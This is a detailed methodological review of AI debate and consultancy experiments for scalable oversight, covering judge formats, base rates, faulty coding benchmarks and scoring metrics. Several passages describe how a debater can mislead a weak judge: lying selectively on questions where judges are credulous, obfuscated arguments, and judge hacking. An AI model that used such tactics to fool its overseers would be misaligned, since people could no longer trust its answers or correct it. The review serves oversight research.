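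The study includes fewer wrong choices than its size suggests. With 128 questions in each task, the percentages imply that the model got roughly 46 questions wrong in the tasks with a hidden source, 102 in the other text-only tasks and 37 in the image task. These questions are also atypical, since a consultant defending a wrong answer convinced judges more often when it would have picked that answer itself than when the answer was assigned at random. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average. Another possible explanation is that a model argues better for a mistake it believes in. Their method cannot separate the two explanations because both apply to the same questions.

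The judges in these sessions were given the instructions for assigned consultancy, so they did not know that the consultant agreed with its side. A judge who knew would have good reason to trust the consultant more, which would raise both accuracy and the false positive rate. The consultant was also not trained to be convincing. Its "choice" was the answer it gave to a direct question, so the study does not test Roger's claim about trained consultants.

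### Debate only where two experts disagree

Open debate still makes the antagonist defend the option the protagonist did not choose, which is usually the wrong one. In *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning* (Ranaldi and Ranaldi, 2026), two expert models instead each argue only for an answer that fits their own beliefs, so they debate only when they disagree, and a third model judges the debate. Across six tasks, some multilingual and some involving images, this consistently did better than relying on a single expert.

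When two experts disagree on a question with a single correct answer, one of them must be right if there are only two options, but both can be wrong if there are more. Suppose each expert is right 60% of the time, independently. With two options, they disagree on 48% of questions, and every resulting debate includes the right answer. With four options, and errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, they disagree on 58.7% of questions. On 10.7% of all questions they disagree and are both wrong, so about 18% of the debates do not include the right answer.

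Questions on which the experts agree never reach the judge, but they need checking too. In the two-option version the experts agree on 52% of questions, and on 16% of all questions they agree on the wrong answer, so an agreed answer is right only about 69% of the time. With four options it is right 87% of the time, because two experts who err independently rarely pick the same wrong answer. Real models often share training data and so share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. An experimenter using this design should grade a sample of the agreed answers and report their accuracy next to the judge's.

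### Debaters who write their own answers

In a two-proposer debate, each side writes its own answer, as the players could in the 2018 proposal. No system has to defend a view it rejects, and the answers contain the kind of errors that models really make. However, neither answer is guaranteed to be correct. Elasky and Nakasako tested two-proposer debate on coding and reasoning tasks, and it did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions.

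The design also has a problem with incentives. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that they abandoned it early because debaters judged only on the quality of their own final answers have no reason to engage with each other. Assigned answers give them a reason, because exposing a flaw in one side's case helps the other side win.

Some researchers switched to a proposer-critic debate. The critic may agree with the proposed solution, and after some rounds of rebuttal the judge rules on that one answer. In Kenton's open debate, the second model must oppose the first, though Kenton suggested letting the critic choose so that the comparison with open consultancy would be fair. In the proposer-critic debates, the stronger proposers were right on 55% to 78% of questions, depending on the task, so the judge could not assume that half the answers were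 correct.

### Should a model have to argue for what it thinks is false?

Much of the appeal of the free designs is that they don't force a system to lie. Chatbots are trained to be honest, and Kenton and colleagues list this among their limitations because it may handicap whichever side has to be dishonest. A judge can then score well by noticing reluctance, and that score doesn't show how the judge would do against a system that lies willingly. Ordinary use doesn't require forced lying either, since people who ask a question want the system's best answer, not a random one.

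The counterargument is that scalable oversight is meant for cases where the system is not on the judge's side. A commenter on the work of Elasky and colleagues described a critic that is free to agree as a "scaffolded grader" and argued that researchers should test the adversarial setting. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their design is not adversarial and said they want to train models in both kinds of game.

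The reply has the stronger argument about what to aim for, but assigning answers to an honest model does not achieve it. The pilots with non-programmers used assigned answers and still lacked an adversary. The write-up proposed using models that have not been trained to avoid lying, or models that researchers deliberately train to mislead. An experimenter can check for this problem with little extra work by including some assigned consultancies. If judges see through nearly every consultant with a wrong answer, the liars are too weak for the debate results to provide much evidence about deception.

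Random assignment also understates how often a capable adversary would succeed, because such an adversary would choose when to lie. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers on half of the questions and 60% on the other half. An AI system that has to lie on questions picked at random succeeds 35% of the time. One that can tell which questions are in the second half can lie only on those and succeed 60% of the time. Open consultancy, unlike assigned consultancy, can represent such a system if the experimenter trains the consultant to convince the judge.

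### Counting the cases before running anything

When AI systems write their own answers, both answers can be right or both can be wrong, and how often each case occurs limits how accurate any judge can be. An experimenter can calculate these frequencies before running any debates. If two answers are each right 60% of the time, independently of each other, both are wrong 16% of the time, so a judge who must choose between them can be right at most 84% of the time.

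- Both are right in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs.
- Neither is right in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%.
- Exactly one is right in the remaining 48%.

This assumes that every question is equally hard. If instead half of the questions are easy, with each answer right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with each answer right 25% of the time, the average is still 60%. Among the easy questions, both answers are right in 90.25% of pairs, exactly one in 9.5% and neither in 0.25%. Among the hard ones, the figures are 6.25%, 37.5% and 56.25%. The bottom row of the next table averages the two halves.

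| Pairs | Both right | Exactly one right | Neither right | Judge who flips a coin | Perfect judge, forced choice | Judge who is right on 76% of one-right pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned answers | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 76% |
| 60% on every question | 36% | 48% | 16% | 60% | 84% | 72.5% |
| Half at 95%, half at 25% | 48.25% | 23.5% | 28.25% | 60% | 71.75% | 66.1% |

In the bottom row, even a perfect judge endorses a right answer less than 72% of the time. A judge who flips a coin now scores 60%, the models' own accuracy, instead of 50%, so a reported 60% could reflect no judging ability. A perfect judge beats the coin by half the share of pairs with exactly one right answer, which is 50 points with assigned answers, 24 in the second row and 11.75 in the third. The last column uses the accuracy that the signal detection model gave for a judge with a d′ of 1, and this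 same ability produces a different score in each row.

The general rule is short. If p is the average accuracy and v is the variance of accuracy from question to question, then, for two answers from the same model:

- both right: p² + v
- neither right: (1 − p)² + v
- exactly one right: 2p(1 − p) − 2v

In the example, each half lies 0.35 from the average, so v is 0.35² = 0.1225. Variation in difficulty reduces the share of pairs with exactly one right answer, the only case in which the judge's pick matters. It raises the shares with two right answers and two wrong answers by equal amounts. If the model always got some questions right and always got the rest wrong, no pair would have exactly one right answer.

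Researchers can estimate the mix of pairs with no, one or two right answers for a real model without running any debates. They sample several answers to each question in a pilot and grade them. If k of n answers to a question are right, the share of possible pairs with exactly one right is k(n − k) divided by n(n − 1)/2. With four right out of ten, 24 of 45 pairs (53%) have exactly one right answer, 15 have none and 6 have two. Averaging these shares over the questions gives the mix. For two different models whose shares of right answers to a question are p and q, the share of pairs with two right answers is pq, the share with none is (1 − p)(1 − q), and the rest have exactly one.

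The pilot also shows whether a dataset is worth using. If a model is right 98% of the time, at most about 39 of every 1,000 questions will produce a pair with exactly one right answer. Elasky and colleagues dropped several datasets because their models already scored near the maximum on them. They dropped others because the answer key was unreliable, a common fault in machine-generated labels, and a bad key would distort every figure in the count.

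### Reporting by case, and what filtering hides

An experimenter should report how many pairs have one, two or no right answers, and the judge's results for each group. Accuracy on pairs with one right answer measures whether the judge can tell the right answer from the wrong one, where guessing would score 50% on average. A judge forced to choose between two right answers is always correct, so these pairs should be counted but not used as evidence of judging ability. For pairs with no right answer, the useful measures are how confident the judge was in the answer it picked and, if the format allowed it, how often it rejected both.

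A shortcut is to keep only the pairs with exactly one right answer. This restores the guarantee of a correct answer, so random guessing again scores 50% and a judge can again find the right answer by ruling out the other. The scores are then easier to compare with those from assigned answers. One advantage over assigning answers is that the wrong answers are mistakes a model made while trying to be right.

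In the example with easy and hard questions, the filter removes 76.5% of the pairs, including all those in which neither answer is right. It also raises the share of hard questions from half to about 80%, because easy questions seldom produce a wrong answer to pair with a right one. But the hardest questions, which the model never gets right, disappear completely. A judge who scores 76% on the filtered pairs would endorse a right answer 66.1% of the time on the full set. If a paper reports only the first number, readers cannot work out the second.

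Filtering also needs the answer key, which nobody will have when the method is in real use. Keeping only the pairs that disagree needs no key, but it lets through pairs of different wrong answers. An experimenter who filters should therefore publish the share of pairs removed and why, and should run the same judge on the removed pairs with the same instructions. If the judge has learned from the filtered set that one answer is always right, its results on the pairs with two wrong answers will show how much that assumption misleads it.

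## Asking the judge to compare two answers when both may be wrong

A two-proposer debate can give the judge two wrong answers, so the judge needs a way to reject both. Adding that option to the instructions takes only a few words, but getting the judge to use it is harder. Without a guarantee that one answer is correct, a judge who still reasons by elimination will accept wrong answers because someone refuted the alternative.

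### Three verdict formats

| Format | Possible verdicts | Right verdict when both answers are wrong | What the judge cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one | A or B | None | Doubt about both answers |
| Pick one or neither | A, B or neither | Neither | That both answers are right |
| Rule on each | Correct or incorrect, for A and for B | Incorrect twice | Which answer is better, if both get the same ruling |

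Most of the experiments with assigned answers use the first format, including the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues.

A verdict of "neither" can mean that both answers are wrong, or only that neither has been proved. Anthropic (2023), in a progress update on its debate research, described the second kind, in which a debate goes undecided if neither side gives a complete and convincing argument. The aim was to limit the damage from obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument so complicated that nobody can find the flaw. A judge may think that A is probably right and still find it unproven. Scoring "neither" against an answer key penalizes that judge for being careful. The instructions should therefore say which meaning applies, or offer "both are wrong" and "I can't tell" as separate verdicts.

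Ruling on each answer also has a drawback, because the judge again needs a threshold for calling an answer correct. Under the signal detection model, a judge with a d′ of 1 rules correctly on 69% of answers, so both rulings are right for only 48% of pairs if the two are independent.

An experimenter can avoid committing to one format by asking the judge for four probabilities that add up to 100%: only A is right, only B is right, both are right, and neither is right. The doubtful judge in the earlier example, who gave A a 0.30 chance of being right and B a 0.10 chance, would enter 27, 7, 3 and 63. From one set of sessions, the experimenter could work out afterwards that this judge would choose A in a forced choice and reject both answers in the other two formats.

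The format must also handle debaters who give the same answer. *AI safety via debate* allowed this in 2018, and *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* argues that allowing it is the best option for realistic use. A judge can't meaningfully choose between identical answers, but a judge who rules on each answer separately can accept or reject both.

### When each debater refutes the other

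In the earlier example, two answers are each right 60% of the time, independently of each other, so exactly one is right in 48% of pairs and neither is right in 16%. We now also assume that the question has one correct answer, and that a convincing refutation is five times as likely to appear against a wrong answer as against a right one.

| What the judge has learned | Neither is right | A is right | A is right, if one answer is guaranteed |
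|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 16% | 60% | 50% |
| The answers contradict each other | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
| They contradict each other, and A's debater refutes B | 35.7% | 53.6% | 83.3% |
| They contradict each other, and each debater refutes the other | 62.5% | 18.75% | 50% |

The bottom row works as follows. Three cases remain once the answers contradict each other.

1. Only A is right. This has a starting chance of 0.24, and a refutation of the wrong answer B multiplies its weight by 5, giving 1.2.
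2. Only B is right. By the same working, its weight is also 1.2.
3. Neither is right. This has a starting chance of 0.16, and two refutations of wrong answers multiply it by 25, giving 4.

The weights add up to 6.4, and the case where neither answer is right has a weight of 4, so its probability is 4/6.4, or 62.5%. Without a guaranteed correct answer, the transcript is therefore good evidence that both debaters are wrong, and the judge should reject both answers. With the guarantee, that case is impossible and the two refutations cancel out, so the judge is back at 50% and has to guess.

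This holds only if neither refutation assumes that the debater's own answer is right. A debater who finds an input that crashes the other's program has given evidence against that program, whatever the right answer is. But one who argues "your answer is wrong because mine is right" has only repeated that the two answers differ, which the judge already knew. If both debaters argue this way, the judge is still in the second row, where the best guess is that one of the answers is right. The judge therefore needs to check whether each objection would still hold if the debater making it were also wrong.

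### Elasky and Nakasako's experiment

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako published a test of what judges do when AI systems write their own answers. They paired a stronger debater with a weaker judge from the same model family. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini argued before GPT-5-nano, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B argued before Qwen3-4B. All four are small models, much weaker than the strongest systems of that time.

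They took coding tasks from BigCodeBench+, their corrected version of BigCodeBench, a public set of Python problems with automatic tests that check whether a program is correct. They took reasoning tasks from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers from a few examples the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, then applies it to a new grid.

In each session, the models first wrote their answers. Two rounds of speeches followed, in which both sides spoke at the same time, without seeing the other's speech for that round. The judge could rule that both answers were right, both were wrong, or only one was right. The experiment compared seven formats.

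| Format | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Two-proposer debate | Two solutions, and speeches in which each author can respond to the other |
| Two consultants | Two solutions, each with its author's speeches, and no contact between the authors |
| Two solutions, no speeches | The solutions only |
| Proposer-critic debate | One solution, and an exchange between its author and a critic |
| One consultant | One solution and its author's speeches |
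| One solution, no speeches | The solution only |
| Judge alone | The question, which the judge answers itself |

The formats without speeches were the most informative comparison because they separate the value of seeing a strong model's answer from the value of hearing arguments for it.

### How often both answers were wrong

Both GPT-5-mini proposers were right on 82% of coding questions and 44% of ARC-AGI questions. Both Qwen3-8B proposers were right on 67% and 6%, respectively. Elasky and Nakasako also report that the GPT-5 debaters' individual accuracy was nearly 84% on the coding tasks and between 44% and 48% on ARC-AGI.

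Each proposer is right in 84% of rounds, and both are right in 82%. If these figures describe the same rounds, each proposer is right alone in only 2%, so exactly one answer is right in about 4% of rounds and both are wrong in about 14%. Two copies of one model therefore mostly fail on the same questions. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in under 3% of rounds.

When both answers may be wrong, refuting one can make the other much less likely to be right. Before the debate, A's answer has an 84% chance of being right. B is wrong in 16% of rounds, and both are wrong in 14%, so if the judge learns for certain that B is wrong, the chance that A is right falls to 2/16, or 12.5%. If one answer were guaranteed to be correct, the same discovery would raise that chance to 100%. On ARC-AGI, the chance that A is right once B is known to be wrong is at most about 8%.

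A forced choice would have been almost useless on these coding tasks, because a judge who flipped a coin would pick a correct answer 84% of the time and a perfect judge would do so 86% of the time. The judge therefore needed to rule on each answer separately. The baseline for those rulings is about 84% accuracy, which a judge can reach by accepting every answer and never catching a mistake.

### What the judges accepted

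On the coding tasks with the GPT-5 models, the judge accepted 30% of the wrong answers when it saw two solutions and no speeches. It accepted 39% with two consultants and 90% in two-proposer debate. The 90% rate is three times the 30% rate but only 2.3 times the 39% rate, although Elasky and Nakasako describe debate as tripling both.

When both answers were wrong, the judge's verdicts were right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after hearing two consultants. The corresponding error rates, 89% and 38%, are close to the false positive rates. We would expect this if nearly all the wrong answers came in pairs, so the accuracy figures and the false positive rates should count as one finding.

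Elasky and Nakasako also compared the verdict on each question with the one from the format without speeches. Adding two consultants' speeches changed 4.6% of verdicts. Adding a debate changed 21%, and 76% of those changes made the verdict worse. The debate therefore turned about 16% of all verdicts from right to wrong and at most 5% from wrong to right, a net loss of about 11 percentage points. The consultants' speeches did little harm mostly because they rarely changed the judge's verdict.

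In nearly every condition, the judge was at least as accurate with only the solutions as with any speeches added. On the coding tasks, it did significantly better without speeches than with either kind of debate, and on ARC-AGI it matched the best format with speeches. Judges were more accurate with the solutions than when answering the question alone, but Elasky and Nakasako attribute that gain to seeing a stronger model's solution.

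The wider comparison between debate and consultancy covered 16 conditions, combining two datasets, two model families, one or two proposers, and speeches with or without an extra selection step. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 conditions, tied in four, and did better in one, which had a single proposer. In the eight conditions with two proposers, debate significantly lowered accuracy in six and made no difference in two.

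This looks like the opposite of what Kenton and colleagues found, since open debate made their judges harder to mislead. The results probably differ because a wrong protagonist in their open debate always faced an antagonist defending the truth, whereas a wrong proposer in the coding tasks usually faced another wrong proposer.

### Why a judge would accept both

Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. A judge with no guarantee that one answer is right could easily make this mistake, but the mistake cannot explain a false positive rate as high as 90%. A judge who believed that exactly one answer was right would accept one of the two in every both-wrong pair, which gives a false positive rate of 50% for those pairs. The few pairs with one right answer could raise the overall rate to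 about 56%, but only if the judge chose the wrong answer in all of them.

If the 90% rate counts individual answers, as the researchers' definition suggests, the judge must have accepted both answers in more than three-quarters of the pairs where both were wrong. This fits their preliminary observation that judges were biased towards calling both answers correct.

The rules may have encouraged this, because they give the debaters no reason to attack each other. If both debaters spend their speeches defending themselves and politely answering questions, they can look like two experts whose solutions both work. A forced choice gives them a reason to attack, but it prevents the judge from rejecting both answers. To get both benefits, an experimenter could let the judge rule on each answer separately and reward a debater for showing that the other answer is wrong.

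If that explanation is right, transcripts of debates where the judge accepted two wrong answers should contain fewer specific objections than transcripts where the judge rejected both. If they contain just as many, the judge is ignoring good objections, and changing the debaters' incentives will not help much.

### Better speeches and harder tasks

The models in this study had not been trained to debate. To get an idea of what training might do, Elasky and Nakasako had the debater write four versions of each speech and kept the one with the highest score. The answers stayed the same, so any gain had to come from the arguments.

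On ARC-AGI, asking the judge to compare two answers raised accuracy in debate by 2.8 to 7.5 points with the GPT-5 models and by 0.4 to 6.8 points with the Qwen models. In consultancy, the change ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 0.4. The clearest case is proposer-critic debate with the GPT-5 models.

| ARC-AGI, one proposer, GPT-5 models | One version of each speech | Best of four | Change |
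|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 72.6% | 80.1% | +7.5 |
| Consultancy | 78.0% | 75.0% | −3.0 |

Debate gained 10.5 points relative to consultancy and overtook it, which it did in no other condition. The judge's false positive rate in debate fell by 14.7 points. Elasky and Nakasako think debate speeches vary more in quality than consultants' speeches, so choosing among four speeches helps debate more.

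Of the eight such comparisons, the four with a single proposer were all statistically significant. Two favoured debate on ARC-AGI, and two favoured consultancy on the coding tasks, where the differences were only about two points. None of the four two-proposer comparisons was significant. Better speeches helped judges ruling on one answer with a critic present, but did not reliably help judges comparing two answers, and those sessions had the 90% false positive rate.

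Picking the best of four drafts is also a weak substitute for training. *debate with self play best of n optimization*, a later study of proposer-critic debate, found that picking the best of ten drafts raised accuracy by 20% to 40% and in some cases produced judge hacking, meaning arguments that win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Optimization improves the speeches of debaters defending wrong answers as well as those defending right ones.

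On the hardest questions, where most of the proposers failed, proposer-critic debate beat consultancy by 18.4 points on a measure that Elasky and Nakasako call answer accuracy. However, consultancy had higher verdict accuracy at every level of difficulty, and it also had higher answer accuracy on easy and medium questions. Debate's advantage on the hardest questions also comes from sessions with one proposer, so it is weak evidence about comparing two answers.

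### Faulty tests or credulous judges?

Elasky and Nakasako originally blamed the judges for believing plausible arguments too readily. An appendix to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, their later paper with Naman Goyal, instead attributes the 90% to faulty specifications and tests in BigCodeBench.

Some of the tests do have faults. One task asks for a series of dates covering a range and states that the start and end dates are both included. The range from 1 to 10 January therefore has ten dates, but the test passes only programs that return nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted both, but the test failed both. In another task, the function must read a constant that the test file never defines, so every possible program fails. Faulty tests like these tend to fail every correct answer, so when both answers are correct, the experimenter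 records both as wrong. If the judge correctly accepts them, that counts as two false positives.

The researchers' audit flagged 646 of the 1,140 tasks. The most common fault was an ambiguous specification (552 cases), followed by broken tests (358). Another 243 tests were too weak, which causes the opposite error by letting wrong programs pass. The audit also found nine out of ten faults that users had already publicly reported. But the AI model that did most of the flagging had read the debate transcripts, so an argument that misled the judge might also have persuaded the model that the question was unfair. The researchers checked this model against a stronger one on only five transcripts.

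The two accounts also differ on which data the experiment used. The appendix lists version 0.1.2 of the original BigCodeBench, while the February account lists the corrected BigCodeBench+. The corrected set seems more likely. According to Elasky and Nakasako, 171 of the original 1,140 tasks had broken tests. If those tests failed every program, even two perfect proposers could both pass on at most 85% of tasks, which makes 82% implausibly high for a small model.

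Even so, the corrected set probably still had many faults. The first clean-up identified at most 379 faulty tasks (171 with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous specifications), so the later audit flagged at least 267 that the first had missed. If the experiment used all 1,140 tasks, the 14% of rounds where both answers were wrong would be only about 160 tasks, so the remaining faults could affect a large part of them.

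Part of the appendix's explanation, though, implies a lower false positive rate rather than a higher one. The appendix says that faulty tests hurt debate most because a critic can truthfully predict that the program will fail. A judge who believed that critic would reject the program, and the verdict would count as correct because the tests reject it too. The rate rises only when the judge believes a proposer who truthfully defends a sound program. That can also happen with consultants, and the judge accepted only 39% there.

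A calculation puts an upper limit on how much the faulty tests can explain. It assumes that every format used the same answers and tests, as the question-by-question comparison implies.

1. Without speeches, the judge accepted 30% of the answers that the tests failed. Suppose it recognises 80% of sound answers. Then sound answers make up at most 0.30/0.80 = 37.5% of the answers that the tests failed, or the judge would have accepted more than 30%.
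2. In debate, the judge accepted 90% of the same answers. Even if it accepted every sound one, that covers only 37.5 of the 90 points.
3. The other 52.5 points must come from the 62.5% of answers that really were wrong. The judge therefore accepted at least 84% of those.

So if the judge is reasonably good at recognising sound answers, faulty tests cannot make the result favour debate. In this extreme case the comparison gets worse for debate, because every answer the judge accepted without speeches was sound.

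The conclusion depends on the 80% figure. If ambiguous specifications made sound answers look wrong, so that the judge recognised only 40% of them without speeches, then up to 75% of the failed answers could be sound. The actual false positive rate in debate could then be as low as 60%. Of the 60 points by which debate raised acceptance, 45 would be sound answers that the judge had wrongly rejected before, and debate would have done more good than harm on these tasks. This scenario seems unlikely. On a set where most answers were right, the judge was significantly more accurate without speeches than with a debate, which would be hard if it rejected most sound answers.

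ARC-AGI gives some independent support for the February finding. Debate significantly lowered accuracy in six of the eight two-proposer comparisons, and only four of the eight used the coding tasks, so at least two of the drops must have been on ARC-AGI. Broken Python tests can't explain those drops, because an ARC-AGI answer is scored by whether its grid matches the target.

The finding that two-proposer debate made these judges accept far more answers therefore still holds. But 90% is not a reliable estimate of how often judges accept wrong answers, because some of those answers were probably right. Someone could settle the question by reading the roughly 160 both-wrong tasks by hand, or by repeating the two-proposer debates on the version of the dataset that the researchers have since re-reviewed. Elasky and colleagues dropped BigCodeBench instead.

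### Getting judges to reject more

A second answer does not always help a judge who rules on each answer separately. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a small test with two consultants on CodeContests+, a set of competitive programming problems with better tests. Each consultant wrote and defended its own program without seeing the other's. The judge was scored with macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so always agreeing gains it little. Adding the second consultant changed a 35-billion-parameter judge's score from 0.695 to 0.717, which is within the noise, but significantly lowered a 4-billion-parameter judge's score from 0.694 to 0.638. If one of the two answers had been guaranteed correct, the second would have been evidence about the first, but here it mostly gave the smaller judge another plausible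 argument to believe.

Judges can accept far fewer wrong answers when the method gives them more chances to check. *VeRA* (2026), a paper on producing verified reasoning data, reports a debate procedure that classified each of 195 candidate answers to 58 problems as right or wrong. A single GPT-5.2 judge accepted 24.7 wrong answers per run on average, and the debate accepted 3.0. The published rates imply that 58 of the candidates were right and 137 were wrong, so the false positive rate was about 18% for the single judge and 2% for the debate. The debate also rejected fewer right answers, 21.0 per run instead of 27.7.

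However, the debate used up to 25 model calls for each candidate, while the single judge used one. A fairer comparison would give the single judge 25 attempts and take a vote. Debate still rejected more than a third of the right answers, partly because some of the AI systems raised false objections. The number of right candidates equals the number of problems, so each problem may have exactly one. If so, a judge who saw all of a problem's candidates together could use elimination, and the result may not carry over to sets in which every candidate is wrong.

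Training the judge is another option. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* reports that with a fixed judge, consultancy became less accurate as the AI system grew more capable, while debate's accuracy held steady. With trained judges, debate was only about as effective as consultancy. The paper recommends training the judge on exactly the quantity the method is meant to produce. For two free answers, that means training on pairs where both, one or neither is right, and rewarding the judge for ruling accurately on each answer.

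### Removing the right answer on purpose

The February experiment compares formats on naturally occurring pairs, so the pairs with two wrong answers also come from harder questions and faultier tests. An experimenter can isolate the effect of removing the right answer by replacing it with a wrong one and changing nothing else.

1. Sample ten or more answers to each question from one model and grade them.
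2. Keep the questions that produced at least one right answer and two different wrong ones, W1 and W2.
3. Show some judges the right answer with W1, and show others W2 with W1. Use the same instructions, order of speakers and length limits for both groups.
4. Have the judge rule on each answer, and compare how often the two groups accept W1.

A judge who assesses each answer on its merits should accept W1 equally often in both groups. If judges accept W1 more often when it appears next to W2, they are comparing the answers instead of checking each one. The speeches will differ between the groups because W1 faces a different opponent, so the experimenter should also run both pairings without speeches. The gap without speeches measures the effect of the rival answer, and any further gap comes from the debate.

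Police lineups pose the same problem. A witness who looks for the best match to their memory will pick somebody even if the culprit is absent, so officers commonly warn witnesses that the culprit may not be there. A judge's instructions should include a similar warning, and the experimenter should leave it out for some judges to test whether it has an effect. A multiple-choice test can also replace the right option with "none of the above". That phrase should also appear on questions that keep the right option, or the judge can learn to reject the other options whenever it appears.

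Like filtering, step 2 leaves out the questions that the model always gets wrong, so the experimenter should also report results on natural pairs, which requires a large sample. If both answers are wrong in 14% of pairs, as estimated for the GPT-5 models on the coding tasks, collecting 100 such pairs takes about 700 questions, and even then the margin of error on the judge's accuracy is up to ten points either way.

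## Asking the judge whether a single answer is correct

An experimenter who shows the judge one answer and asks whether it is correct always gives the judge a correct option, because either "the answer is correct" or "the answer is not correct" must be true. This holds whoever wrote the answer and however hard the question is, and the experimenter does not need an answer key. If the judge must instead choose between two answers written by AI systems, both can be wrong. For example, suppose the question is which numbers give 9 when squared, and the two answers are "9 and −9" and "4.5". A judge choosing between them has no correct option, but a judge asked whether "9 and −9" is correct can say no.

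When the judge is asked whether a single answer A is correct, the guarantee that one of the two options is right gives the judge no information about A. If two answers A and B contradict each other and one is guaranteed to be right, the judge's belief in A rises from a to a/(a + b), where a and b are the judge's initial probabilities for A and B. If B is the denial of A, then b is 1 − a, and the formula gives a again. The doubtful judge who started at 0.30 and rose to 0.75 in the two-answer case therefore stays at 0.30 here.

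A judge can still use elimination on the claim itself, since proof that "A is not correct" is false shows that A is correct. Refuting one objection to A is much weaker evidence. Suppose the question asks for the square roots of 9, and a critic attacks the answer "9 and −9" by saying that a number can have only one square root. The proposer can rightly reply that 9 has two, but the answer is still wrong, because the roots are 3 and −3.

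The experimenter also has to define whether "correct" refers to the final answer or to the argument for it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* left mathematics out of its main experiments because of this ambiguity. In one pilot debate on an inequality problem, the proposer gave the right final number, but the critic accepted the most important step without checking it, so it was doubtful whether the argument was correct.

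### What the judge loses

A judge shown only one answer can't compare it with another, so the judge needs a threshold for calling it correct. Under the signal detection model, a judge with a d′ of 1 is right 76% of the time when choosing between two answers, but 69% of the time when judging single answers, half of which are correct.

The share of right answers now depends on how good the proposer is, so it usually won't be half. If 73.7% of answers are right, as in one of the experiments below, the judge with a d′ of 1 gets the most verdicts right by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to about −0.5. The judge then accepts 94% of right answers but also 70% of wrong ones, and is right 77% of the time, only three percentage points more than a judge who accepts everything.

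A rejection also leaves the question without an answer, whereas a forced choice always produces one. The experimenter can ask the proposer to try again, but every attempt gives the judge another chance to accept a wrong answer. If the judge accepts 47% of wrong answers and the proposer can't solve the question, the judge has an 85% chance of accepting at least one of three wrong attempts, assuming independent verdicts. An experimenter should fix the number of attempts in advance and report how many questions end without an accepted answer.

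### The proposer-critic experiments

The May 2026 paper tested this format with five pairs of models, each with a stronger model as proposer and critic and a weaker one from the same family as judge. Two pairs worked on the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the grid puzzles in the February study of two-proposer debate. The other three worked on 976 programming problems from CodeContests+. On their own, the judges solved far fewer puzzles than the models they supervised. In one pair, the judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%. The gaps were smaller on the programming problems, between 8 and 13 points.

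The critic chose its stance after reading the proposer's answer and could not change it later. Both sides then gave two rounds of simultaneous speeches. The judge, who also saw the task, then ruled on the answer.

The main baseline was open consultancy. There were also two shorter formats. One showed the judge only the answer, and the other added the critic's opening statement. With one exception, the formats for each pair reused the same answers, so a difference in verdicts comes from the added text.

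### Accuracy, macro-F1 and Youden's J

When most answers are right, accuracy rewards a judge who accepts everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, the average of two scores.

- F1 for right answers is 2 × (right answers accepted), divided by that same number plus all of the judge's mistakes.
- F1 for wrong answers is 2 × (wrong answers rejected), divided by that same number plus all of the judge's mistakes.

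If 608 of 1,000 answers are right and a judge accepts all 1,000, the judge's accuracy is 60.8%. The judge makes 392 mistakes, so F1 for right answers is 1,216/1,608, or 0.756. F1 for wrong answers is 0 because the judge rejects none, so macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.378.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. For this judge, it is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%. Youden's J is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, which here is 100% − 100% = 0. J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the two carry the same information. J is 0 for every judge who guesses, whatever proportion of answers they accept.

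In discussing their results, Elasky and colleagues gave 60.8% and 0.378 to describe Anthropic's Opus 4.5 judging a consultancy by Opus 4.6. The arithmetic is right, but their tables show that this judge rejected some answers. The published percentages imply the following counts for 119 puzzles, of which the proposer got 72 right and 47 wrong.

| What Opus 4.5 saw | Right answers accepted (of 72) | Wrong answers accepted (of 47) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Youden's J |
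|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 47 | 19 | 63.0% | 0.621 | 0.25 |
| Consultancy | 69 | 33 | 69.7% | 0.615 | 0.26 |
| The answer and the critic's opening | 71 | 23 | 79.8% | 0.761 | 0.50 |
| Full debate | 71 | 22 | 80.7% | 0.773 | 0.52 |
| A judge who accepts everything | 72 | 47 | 60.5% | 0.377 | 0 |

The top two rows have almost the same macro-F1 and J, but the judge makes opposite mistakes in them. It rejected 25 right answers when it saw no argument, and accepted 33 wrong ones after hearing the consultant. This difference isn't visible in a single summary number, so a study should always also publish the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

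### Where debate helped

Debate raised macro-F1 over consultancy on three of the five pairs.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy | Wrong answers accepted, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | 70% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | 49% | 22% |
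| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 61% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | 38% | 43% |

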